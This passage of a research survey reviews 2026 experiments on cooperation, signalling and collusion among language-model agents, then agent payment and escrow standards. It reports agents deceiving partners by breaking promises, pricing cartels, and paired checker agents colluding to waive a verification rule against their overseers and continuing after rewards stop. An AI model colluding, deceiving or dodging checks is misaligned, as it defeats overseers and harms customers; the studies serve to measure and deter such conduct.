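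The third game, Harvest, was harder. Agents moved around a grid eating apples, which grew back faster where more apples remained nearby. A contract could charge an agent for eating an apple in a sparse area. With contracts, total rewards rose by 33%, and the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13. When only half the agents could sign contracts, those agents earned more than the rest, who responded by harvesting more aggressively.

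Agents did worse when they could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, although Yan and colleagues had expected them to do better. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only five runs of each version of Harvest. But CoopEval found a similar weakness in the trust game, where most models' proposals made cooperation an equilibrium only 50% to 67% of the time.

Real agents would have to trust each other to honour a contract, but in both studies the researchers' software carried out every payment. A signal has to persuade its audience, and several recent experiments have examined signals that cost nothing.

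### Similarity scores

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100%, before they played a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In the first experiment, the researchers made up these scores.

A high score could be a reason to cooperate. Suppose both players intend to defect and one considers cooperating instead. If the other makes the same switch with probability b, cooperating yields 2b on average, while continuing to defect yields 1, so cooperating looks better when b is above one half. This is evidential decision theory, which treats a person's own choice as evidence about what similar people will choose. Causal decision theorists object that one player's choice has no effect on the other's, so defecting gains a point whatever the other does.

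Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then returned to defecting as the score rose further. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every score.

The models trusted the score too readily. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated it as noise when told it was based on random coin tosses or die rolls, and even their cooperation rates sometimes reached 100%. Three other models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

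Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores from the models' answers to existing tests. Scores from questions about morality and personality recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, slightly more than mediation had in CoopEval. Scores from a very hard science and knowledge exam recovered less than 2%, because the models often disagreed. When the models themselves judged one another's answers and reasoning, they usually found a strong resemblance, even on the hard exam.

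In these experiments, the researchers supplied the score. In a market, an agent that always defects could send a forged score of 95% and earn 3 points while its trusting partner got nothing. It would lose nothing by sending the score, so the score would not deter it.

### Gossip

Gossip also requires no sacrifice from the sender, but it usually comes from someone other than the agent being judged. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested gossip in a donation game. A donor can give up c so that a recipient gains a larger amount, b. The donor becomes a recipient in the next round, and no pair meets twice.

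If everyone refuses to help known defectors, a donor who gives pays c now and can expect b next round. If the donor values the next round at γ times the present one, giving is worthwhile when γb ≥ c, or

γ ≥ c/b

This requires other agents to find out what the donor did, so after each round the recipient sent everyone a written comment in one of five tones, from praise to severe criticism.

Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave, while GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, giving rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. In games with a known last round, where the theory predicts defection, models with reasoning mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some ordinary chat models gave anyway.

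The gossip was believable partly because the recipient had seen the donor's choice and had little to gain by lying, since the two would never meet again. Agents could also compare the gossip with their own experience. When the researchers added two defectors that praised each other and slandered everyone else, most models still earned more than the defectors.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the comments with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no shared convention for what the digits meant. It improved with a convention that 1 meant good and 0 meant bad, but several models still cooperated less than they had with written comments. In the simulation by Abolhasani and colleagues, arbitrary signals acquired a meaning over many generations of selection, whereas the language models had only one game to agree on a meaning.

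### Promises in repeated games

An agent has more reason to lie when it describes its own intentions. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, studied such promises using one small model, Gemma-3-12B. They prompted each agent to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive, and the other players did not know which. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with and without messages. The software reversed 10% of their choices, so an honest agent sometimes defected by accident.

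Deceptive agents deliberately broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, neutral agents about 1%, and benevolent agents none. Messages helped the honest agents recover from accidents, and the chance that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. In a simulation of selection among the three types, the deceptive agents died out when agents could send messages.

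Messages had the opposite effect in a four-player game about a shared orchard. Each agent could harvest apples for itself or clean up waste so that apples kept growing for everyone. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceiver had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested.

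Sending messages was free in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deceived agent could stop cooperating with the liar. In the orchard, it couldn't withhold the benefits of cleaning from the liar without harming the other agents. So the agents' ability to respond to a broken promise mattered more than how the promise sounded.

In the same study, a classifier that read the model's internal activations perfectly distinguished planned betrayals from promises broken only by a random reversal, while one that read the agent's private written reasoning did no better than chance. The sample contained only 25 accidental cases, but the result suggests that a developer might sometimes detect an agent's intention without any signal. A trading partner would rarely have access to the activations.

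Cooperation also depends on who can read the messages. In the group games of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), average cooperation rose from 59% without messages to 92% with public ones, but only to 70% when all messages were private. Private messages allowed side deals that nobody could enforce, and Gemini cooperated less with them (31.5%) than with no messages (55.5%).

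### Incentives or wording

These experiments would be poor evidence about real markets if the models were only playing a role suggested by the prompt. Wording does strongly affect how they behave. A short persona description made an otherwise honest Gemma model lie habitually to its partner. Several models in the similarity experiment cooperated less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference.

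Small translation errors can also distort comparisons between languages. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) used prompts in five languages. In the Arabic and Chinese versions, the payoffs were penalties but the goal was to maximise a reward. The researchers therefore treated the prompts as five different tasks, since differences in the results might have nothing to do with language.

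*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that a model is likely to recognise a public goods game from its training data. The model may then repeat a textbook answer without working out what the payoffs imply. Neutral labels, such as the "green" and "brown" that agents chose between in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), might make recognition less likely.

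Incentives still affected cooperation in the gossip experiment. Models with reasoning gave when future rounds made giving worthwhile and mostly refused when a known last round removed that incentive. They generally gave more as the researchers raised the value of future rounds. A model that only repeated a lesson about kindness would not respond this way.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents would cooperate when instructed to but given no individual incentive. Ten copies of a model needed pieces of information from one another to complete tasks. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's revenue, but an agent neither gained nor lost anything by sending a piece. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a simple program that shared everything. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, fewer than the weaker o3-mini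 at 50%.

o3 reached 95% when the software answered all of its requests automatically, so it could do the work. It reached only 15% when the software made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them. An instruction to help the group could therefore fail even when helping carried no penalty. A small private bonus for sharing improved cooperation in models that had been withholding information.

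Unwillingness may not explain every failure, though. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 95% of requests. When the software generated the requests, its performance dropped to 17% of the maximum, possibly because there were too many requests for it to handle.

### From one generation of models to the next

Newer models are less likely to cooperate without a selfish reason. GPT-4o was the only model in CoopEval that often cooperated in the unmodified games, and Kundu and colleagues found the same with a mostly newer set of models. Newer models without reasoning also defected, although earlier research had blamed reasoning for making models selfish. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that these models defect because developers now train them on written reasoning from other models.

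Differences between companies' models also make it hard to generalise. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment in which cooperation rose over ten generations among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined among those running GPT-4o. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences across providers and generations. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), agents exchanged numbers as messages. The structure of the messages was similar across four models, but their effect on behaviour could depend on the model.

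Results that depend on payoffs seem more likely to last as models become more capable than results that depend on habits. A good contract makes cooperation the best choice for any agent that is trying to maximize its points. Cooperation based on similarity could become stronger or weaker. Anthropic found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably, which would strengthen this kind of cooperation. But a more capable model may also notice when a similarity score comes from coin tosses, which could weaken it.

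### The missing test of burned costs

No published experiment appears to have let language-model agents burn points, tokens or computing time to show that they intend to cooperate, though a few come close.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents placed unusually low bids to signal cooperation, and over ten rounds they settled close to the best joint outcome. But the prompt included an instruction to use low bids as a signal, and low bids also saved money if the others followed. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines whether agents that apologise go on to cooperate. It cites research showing that people find an apology more sincere when the person apologising gives up more to make it, but an agent gives up almost nothing by writing one.

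*Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) made agents bid for the right to send messages. Bidding led them to say less, which saved computing resources but gave no evidence of their intentions. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes making it costly for agents to exaggerate their abilities. Nobody has yet built or measured this system. It would test claims of competence, which are easier to check than promises.

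A direct test could follow the human experiments, in which students chose between a group that burned money and one that did not. The agents would first need a hidden difference, so researchers could privately tell half of them that their owner will use them for five rounds on average, and the other half that their owner will withdraw them after one round.

An experiment could use the payoffs and expulsion rule from the earlier worked example and charge agents 3, 5 or 12 points to join. If the agents respond to incentives, both kinds of agent should pay 3, only those that stay should pay 5, and none should pay 12. An agent that paid 12 because the prompt described payment as a sign of commitment would be responding to the wording rather than the incentives.

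Another group should make the same declaration of intent for free, since the human experiments had no such group. A further group could pay a refundable deposit, to compare a nonrefundable payment with a commitment device. Researchers would also need to randomly assign some agents to the paying group, in case paying changes how an agent behaves later.

The other agents should see who paid before choosing partners. The experiment could then measure whether they trusted the payers more and whether the payers were more trustworthy. The similarity scores showed that these are separate questions.

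An agent that gives up tokens or computing time as a signal loses nothing if it has more than it can use. Researchers would have to take the tokens or time from a limited budget that the agent needs for a later task, and check that the loss lowers its score. Neutral labels for the actions would make it harder for a model to recognise the game.

The test would also need many models and many versions of the prompt. The Czech experiment had 372 separate students, but collecting 372 answers from one model to one prompt is closer to asking the same student 372 times.

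## Experiments on collusion between AI agents

Members of a cartel, like those of any group that tries to cooperate, need a reason to trust each other. In the earlier example of two merchant agents, either could earn an extra $2,000 by undercutting a partner that kept its price high. In theory, a deposit can give each agent a reason to believe that the other won't do this, and it can work as well for a price-fixing ring as for an honest partnership. But agents may also charge high prices without having made any commitment to each other.

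### Why high prices do not prove collusion

Most experiments place the price on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price) and treat a high value as a sign of collusion. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that a cartel also needs enforcement, which means the other members must respond to cheating in a way that makes it unprofitable. If no seller cheats, the price doesn't show how the others would have responded.

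Suppose two agents each have a unit cost of $1 and charge $2 because doubling the cost is an easy rule. Their profits look like a cartel's, but either agent could cut its price to $1.80 and win customers without the other retaliating. A better pricing program would fix this, whereas a cartel that punishes price cuts is a matter for a competition authority.

Prices that move together don't prove collusion either. A seller that maximizes only today's profit will cut its price by 29 to 44 cents for every dollar its rival cuts, because that is its most profitable response.

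### The forced-deviation test

Tran and Yu make one seller cheat and observe what the other does.

1. Run the market, pause it and save everything, including each agent's history and notes and the random numbers still to come.
2. Make two copies. Leave one alone. In the other, overwrite one seller's price for a single period, for example with a price 10% lower.
3. Let both copies continue with the same random numbers, so that any later difference comes from the cut.
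4. Compare the other seller's next price in the two copies.
5. Compare what the cheating seller earned in the two copies, from the period of the cut until four to eight periods later.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the test lowers one seller's price to 1.63. If the other seller then charges 1.63 in the altered copy and 1.81 in the untouched one, it has matched the full cut, so its response is 1. Tran and Yu call a response "enforcement" if it is larger than the response of a seller maximising today's profit and the cut loses money.

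The researchers added several checks. Agents that care only about the current period can't collude, so their prices serve as a baseline without strategy. Multiplying all prices and costs by ten should leave a genuine cartel at the same point on the scale, while agents following a fixed rule such as "cost plus 50 cents" will shift. The researchers also told one model, Qwen3-8B, to punish price cuts, and the test detected the punishment.

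The test would miss a seller that tolerates one price cut and punishes only repeated ones. It also requires a market that researchers can copy, which is easy in a simulation but hard with a deployed agent.

### Agents that learned from experience

Q-learning is an older method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it by trial and error. In the pricing game, when a seller cheated by cutting its price, Q-learners cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, and the cheater lost money. This is a real cartel in Tran and Yu's sense, although nobody had instructed the programs to form one.

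The same method gave a different result in a simulated asset market, where informed traders earn more if they all restrain their trading. Q-learners restrained theirs almost as much as a cartel would, scoring 0.86 on the scale. When one traded more aggressively, none of the others reacted, and it gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Random noise had made aggressive orders look bad early in training, so the Q-learners had stopped trying them.

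Tran and Yu also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat choices that earned more than the alternatives. They varied the rival it trained against, then tested two copies of the trained model against each other. The table shows the results of the first training run for each rival.

| Training rival | Profit of two copies (competitive = 1) | Response to a 10% cut | Effect on the cheat |
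|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0 | Gains |
| A copy of itself | About 1.05 | 0 | Unclear |
| One that copied its last price | 1.50 | 0 | Gains |
| One that often undercut it | 1.49 | 1 | Loses |

The agents in the last two rows earn practically the same profits, but only those in the last row punish a rival for cutting its price. The agents in the second-to-last row learned against a rival that copied their last price. They learned to keep their prices high because the rival matched any cut, but they never learned how to respond to a cut because the rival never cut first. When two of these agents are paired, each keeps its price high to avoid a punishment that neither would carry out.

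The undercutting rival charged 10 to 25% less than the monopoly price in about half of all periods. The agent learned to match these cuts, and a pair of agents that match each other's cuts happens to enforce a high price. But the enforcement is weak, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable and only four of nine training runs produced pairs that made a 10% cut unprofitable.

A price war would have stopped the rival's undercutting for ten periods and earned the agent more in the end. But the agent tried one in only 5 to 23 of roughly 40,000 replies to cheating, and never learned to use it. When the researchers replaced one reply in ten with a price war, agents in every run learned to use it, although in three of the four runs the trained pairs did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it. A price war is costly to the seller that starts it, so an agent that learns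 from its own experience may never discover that the threat of one is worthwhile.

### Agents that only had a prompt

Of the nine prompted models that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for undercutting it. When the rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 cut its own by almost the same amount, whereas a seller maximising its immediate profit would have cut its price by only 37% as much. However, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. Its earnings also varied too much to establish whether undercutting it would have been profitable.

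Most of the others followed rules that depended little on the market. A tenfold change in the currency shifted six of seven results on the price scale, which should not happen in a true cartel. In the asset market, no uninstructed model reliably responded to cheating.

The models' responses poorly predicted their actions. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and the open-weight models in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 ever retaliated. Private channels can let agents coordinate without other participants seeing, though *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often planned collusion in their messages but then chose non-collusive actions.

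These results come from two stylised markets, and the trained models were very small. GPT-5.2 was also the only proprietary model that Tran and Yu tested with a high level of reasoning. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b did not punish at the same reasoning level, so reasoning effort alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 did. Other proprietary models might enforce prices more or less often.

### How two agents come to waive a rule

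Agents can also collude against the people who set their rules. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, using pairs of agents that check each other's work over many episodes. Their main result, as Cahyono (2026) reports in *Sticky Collusion*, was that collusion appeared in 94% of runs across ten models. It began either when a pair agreed in their chat to relax a rule or when one agent privately decided to relax it.

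Cahyono used the same environment with code-checking tasks. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each decide whether a piece of code has a bug. They then exchange messages and either accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only after reading its partner's complete log. But a log is at least 2,000 characters long, and each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so the agents can obey the rule only by rejecting. An episode counts as collusive when both agents accept.

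The reward favours breaking the rule. Each agent gets 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges its work correctly. If Bob's work is correct, Alice gains 10 points by accepting it, whatever Bob does. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, neither agent can profit by betraying the other, so they can end up colluding without needing trust or commitment.

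### What keeps them doing it

Cahyono waited until both agents in a pair had accepted in two episodes, then saved their whole history and resumed from it with one thing changed. Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
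| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. But most pairs kept colluding without it, even after being notified that it had ended.

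Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped ended collusion only because the new agent always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, in the order of the table. An agent keeping a bargain should have stopped once its new partner gave nothing in return. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted somewhat less often than they had with their old partners, which might be a response to the rejections or to the new agent's insistence on the rule.

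When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15, while DeepSeek pairs always colluded again in both conditions. When the newcomer came from a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

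Wiping both memories ended collusion in every history. Deleting only the chat, the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts usually didn't end it, although GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when the chat was deleted.

Cahyono also fixed the rule by letting agents send complete logs, and planted faults in Bob's work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never did. The colluding agents were evidently still able and willing to check. Their earlier conduct therefore looks like a workaround for a rule that was impossible to follow, though that doesn't explain why they continued it after the reward was gone.

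An explicit agreement made little difference to how long collusion lasted. Five Gemini histories and four DeepSeek histories began with an agreement, and no GPT-6-Luna history did. When the reward stopped without notice, the Gemini and DeepSeek pairs colluded in every episode, with or without an agreement. When it stopped with notice, Gemini pairs colluded in every episode if they had made an agreement and in 96% of episodes if they had not. Collusion was already so common without an agreement that an agreement could have raised these rates only slightly, if at all.

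A difference did appear when Cahyono deleted the chat. Gemini pairs with an explicit agreement continued to collude in 96% of episodes, compared with only 22% for pairs without one. The agreement had probably left traces elsewhere in the agents' memory, such as in the reasons they gave for their verdicts.

A smaller experiment with GPT-6-Luna tested loyalty directly. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and an honest "no" would take 10 points from the partner. Colluding agents accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work, but they never lied to the auditor to protect a partner in 60 answers. The agents shared a habit of accepting summaries but showed no sign of commitment to each other.

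### Conditions that weaken price collusion

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked for differences between sellers that would bring prices down. Their theory starts from a cartel whose members return to competitive prices for good after anyone cheats. Let a seller earn *d* in a round by cheating, *c* by colluding and *n* under competition, and let ρ be the probability that its rival notices the cheating. The seller stays loyal if it values the next round at δ times the present one, with

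δ ≥ (d − c) / [(d − c) + ρ(c − n)]

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs (5 for cheating a colluding rival, 3 each for colluding and 1 each when both cheat), a seller whose rival notices all cheating will keep colluding only if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If the rival notices only a quarter of the cheating, this minimum rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Collusion should therefore be hard for sellers that are impatient or can't see each other's prices.

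The experiments mostly used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition and up to 1,000 rounds each. Sellers had a unit cost of $1. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two that care only about today | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one that cares only about today | $1.62 | 10% |
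| One sees its rival's prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner with a fixed table | $1.51 | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learner still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| One large model, one smaller | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

Pairing a language model with a Q-learner kept prices unstable, because the language model tended to hold its price steady while the Q-learner kept changing its own. A difference in model size had little effect. The larger model set a high price early on, and the smaller one gradually settled close to it.

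The last column understates how far the larger groups' prices were above the competitive price, which falls as more sellers compete. Solving the same demand equations for five sellers gives a competitive price of about $1.31, and the $1.51 they charged is 15% above that. By the same calculation, four sellers charged about 23% more than the competitive price and three about 46% more. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but competition didn't eliminate their extra profit.

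All these figures are prices, so Tran and Yu's objection applies to them. The $2.00 that three sellers settled on is ambiguous because it is both the monopoly price for three products and exactly twice the cost. The effect of impatience is also ambiguous. A seller instructed to care only about today will charge less for that reason alone, which lowers the average price whether or not the patient seller would have punished that seller.

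Keppo and colleagues also tested an instruction to avoid collusion on agents running GPT-5-mini. Without it, two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. With it, they charged 29% less than the competitive price, about 4 cents above cost. This is good for customers, but few owners would keep an agent that gave up nearly all its profit.

### Deposits that reward informers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed a deposit scheme to break up collusion among robots and other agents that share physical tasks. Every agent hands over an honesty deposit when it joins. An agent that reports its fellow colluders before they do any damage collects their deposits. The scheme gives colluders a reason to betray one another, as a government does when it bribes a member of a militant group to reveal a planned attack.

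If *n* agents collude and each has deposited D, an agent that informs on the others receives (n − 1)D. With three colluders and a deposit of 1,000 each, the informer receives 2,000. Reporting is the better choice when this is more than the informer would earn by colluding. The informer must also make a second deposit, which it loses if the report proves false. Cryptography hides its identity from everyone else.

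In a simulation with ten agents and tasks worth 100 each, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 always colluded when there was no deposit. At the least random setting, Gemini stopped completely at a deposit of 1,000, while DeepSeek still colluded 63% of the time at that amount and stopped only at 2,000. When the models' answers were more random, collusion fell close to zero for all three only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

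Removing parts of the scheme weakened it. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. Without the reward for informing, ChatGPT's rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%. So the models responded to the risk of retaliation and the chance of a reward as well as to the penalty.

However, the models may not have been calculating their payoffs. Liu and colleagues derive a safe deposit of half the number of tasks multiplied by the profit on each. With 1,000 tasks, a deposit of 2,000 is enough only if an agent makes a profit of no more than 4 on a task that pays 100. The formula is cautious, so a smaller deposit might be enough, but the models may also have taken the deposit as a warning that collusion was forbidden.

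Other parts of the evaluation provide less evidence about deterrence. In the simulations that measured how many tasks the group completed, the researchers assigned one colluder to be the informer. These results therefore show the effect of a report, but not whether any agent would choose to make one. The scheme also assumes an honest manager who can tell a true report from a false one.

### Fines under public rules

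*Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), tested fines in a market with two firms and two products. Each firm decides how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on a different product.

The researchers compared three sets of rules. Under the first, the firms simply maximised profit. Under the second, the prompt contained a ban on collusion. The third had a public schedule of penalties and a monitoring program that looked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and, as a last resort, a suspension. Good conduct could reduce the penalties, and the firms received a notice of their current standing in every round.

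| Rules | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% |
| Monitoring and fines | 1.82 | 6% |

Each set of rules had 90 runs across six pairings of models, and monitoring with fines lowered the score in all six pairings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this with much the same condition as for a deposit: the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must at least equal the gain from colluding.

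Suppose dividing the market raises a firm's profit in a round from $1,000 to $1,300. A fine of 35% of the $1,300 is $455, which deters the firm only if the chance of being fined is at least 66%. If the fine is 100%, a chance of about 23% is enough.

The monitoring program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, so the firms were not simply obeying the rules. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Its penalties were based on much the same signs that the researchers used to score collusion. A firm that made a little more of its second product to avoid a fine would therefore score as less collusive, even if customers gained almost nothing. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that.

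An instruction worked surprisingly well for Keppo and colleagues, given how little the written ban did here. GPT-5-mini took part in both experiments, and its average score here rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with the ban. One possible reason is that a seller setting a price can easily see how to obey, since it only has to charge less, while a firm that concentrates on the product it makes most cheaply may not recognise this as collusion.

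### Why some penalties barely worked

Penalties greatly reduced collusion in the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, but Cahyono's unexplained penalty had no reliable effect, partly because it was so small that the pair still gained from colluding. An agent that accepts correct work gains 10 points for a right verdict and loses 10 to the penalty, so it ends up no worse off than if it had rejected the work, and its partner still gains 10 from being accepted. Two agents that both accept correct work therefore finish with 10 points each, compared with nothing if both reject it.

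Cahyono's agents also had to work out what the penalty was for, because they saw only a lower reward. In the other two studies, the agents knew the rules before they acted. When an audit message named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate fell from 66% to 19%. The message had much less effect on DeepSeek and Gemini, so the lack of explanation can't be the only reason agents colluded despite the penalty.

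Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The deposits and fines were in force from the start, while Cahyono's penalty came after the agents had built up a record of accepting summaries and earning points for it. The studies differ in all these ways at once, as well as in their tasks and models, so they can't show which difference mattered most. Introducing the fines halfway through a run, after the firms had divided the market, would help isolate the effect of timing.

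### Deposits between colluders

None of these studies let colluding agents burn money or post deposits to one another. Liu and colleagues come closest, with a theoretical analysis of an attack in which a colluding group demands collateral from each member and confiscates it from anyone who informs. If n colluders have each posted an honesty deposit of D, the collateral must exceed (n − 1)D per member to cancel the reward for informing. For example, three colluders with honesty deposits of 1,000 would each have to put up more than 2,000.

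Liu and colleagues answer that the ring can't confiscate an informer's collateral without knowing who informed. But the members could agree in advance to destroy everyone's collateral after any successful report, so the informer would lose its share even if nobody identified it. Loyal members would lose theirs too, but the threat might be enough to prevent a report.

Contracts that fined defectors made language models more cooperative in games where cooperation benefited all the players, and a colluding group could use similar contracts against outsiders. Tran and Yu also caution that explicit coordination devices might enable collusion that did not occur in their markets. Researchers could conveniently test this in Liu and colleagues' simulation by offering the agents a shared collateral contract and counting how many still inform.

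## Deposits, identities and rituals in deployed agent systems

Agents outside the laboratory can already use blockchain software to pay each other, look up each other's records and lock up a payment until a job is done. Payments go through x402, which launched in May 2025. ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, keeps registries of agents' identities and reviews. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, holds a client's money while another agent works. Gatta and colleagues point out that payments were working before Ethereum's developers wrote the standards for identity and escrow.

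*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents. Only two were final at the time, although developers often deploy a standard while it is still a draft.

### One job from hiring to payment

Suppose a client agent will pay $20 for a translation. It can look for a translator in ERC-8004's identity registry, where each entry should point to a description of the agent's services, and read earlier clients' reviews in the reputation registry. It then opens a job under ERC-8183. As Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, describe it, the job goes through these steps:

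1. The client names a translator, a deadline and an evaluator who will judge the work.
2. The two sides agree on a price, and the client pays $20 into the contract.
3. The translator submits a reference to the finished work.
4. If the evaluator accepts the work, the contract pays the translator. If the evaluator rejects it, the client gets the money back.
5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

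| Who promises | What they promise | What breaking the promise costs |
|---|---|---|
| Client | To pay for good work | It can't back out, because the $20 is already locked up |
| Translator | To do the work well | The fee, if the evaluator notices, and perhaps a bad review |
| Evaluator | To judge honestly | Nothing under the basic contract |

Only the client has put up money, and even its promise is weak if it acts as its own evaluator, which the draft allows. It can then reject a good translation and take the refund.

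The translator makes no deposit. Suppose an honest translation uses $12 worth of computing, leaving a profit of $8 from a $20 fee, while a worthless one costs nothing to produce. If the evaluator mistakenly accepts half of all worthless translations, a cheat earns $10 on average, more than an honest translator. A deposit of more than $4, forfeited whenever the evaluator rejects the work, would make honest work more profitable than cheating.

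Developers can add such rules through optional extensions, but one of the draft's examples puts more of the client's money at risk. A client hires an agent to convert currency and hands over both the fee and the money to be converted. The agent must deposit the converted money before it can submit the job. But if it keeps the client's money and submits nothing, the client gets back only the fee after the deadline.

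Crapis and colleagues state that the evaluator is trusted and that nobody can appeal. They recommend reputation or deposits for valuable jobs. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one developer proposed that evaluators post a forfeitable deposit larger than what they could gain from corruption, and that they be assigned partly at random so that clients can't pick a friendly one. Another post there announced an evaluator service on a test network with "no staking required for now".

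A program can replace the evaluator when it can check the answer. *SoK* (2026), a study of economic infrastructure for agents, tested the escrow on jobs that required hashing a document. The contract recomputed the hash and compared the two, so nobody had to trust an evaluator. No such check exists for a translation. *SoK* also notes that under the basic contract an evaluator can still approve a job after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund.

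Many purchases don't use escrow. In a direct x402 payment, the buyer requests a resource, the seller's server replies with a price, and the buyer signs a payment in USDC, a digital token worth a dollar. A company called a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. The seller gets the money at once, so a seller that delivers something worthless loses only future customers.

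### Registered agents and their reviews

In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wanted protection to grow with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to getting a medical diagnosis. For riskier jobs, they envisaged validators that put up deposits and rerun the job to check the result. But their draft defined only how to request and record such checks, and left the rules for forfeiting deposits to other protocols.

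Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined what people had built by 13 May 2026, three and a half months after the registries went live on Ethereum. They found no working validation registry on the three networks they studied, so the part of the design that involved deposits was missing, though the other two registries were busy.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
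|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

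Of about 173,000 registered agents, around 12,000 had a valid file that declared a service. On Ethereum, more than half had no file.

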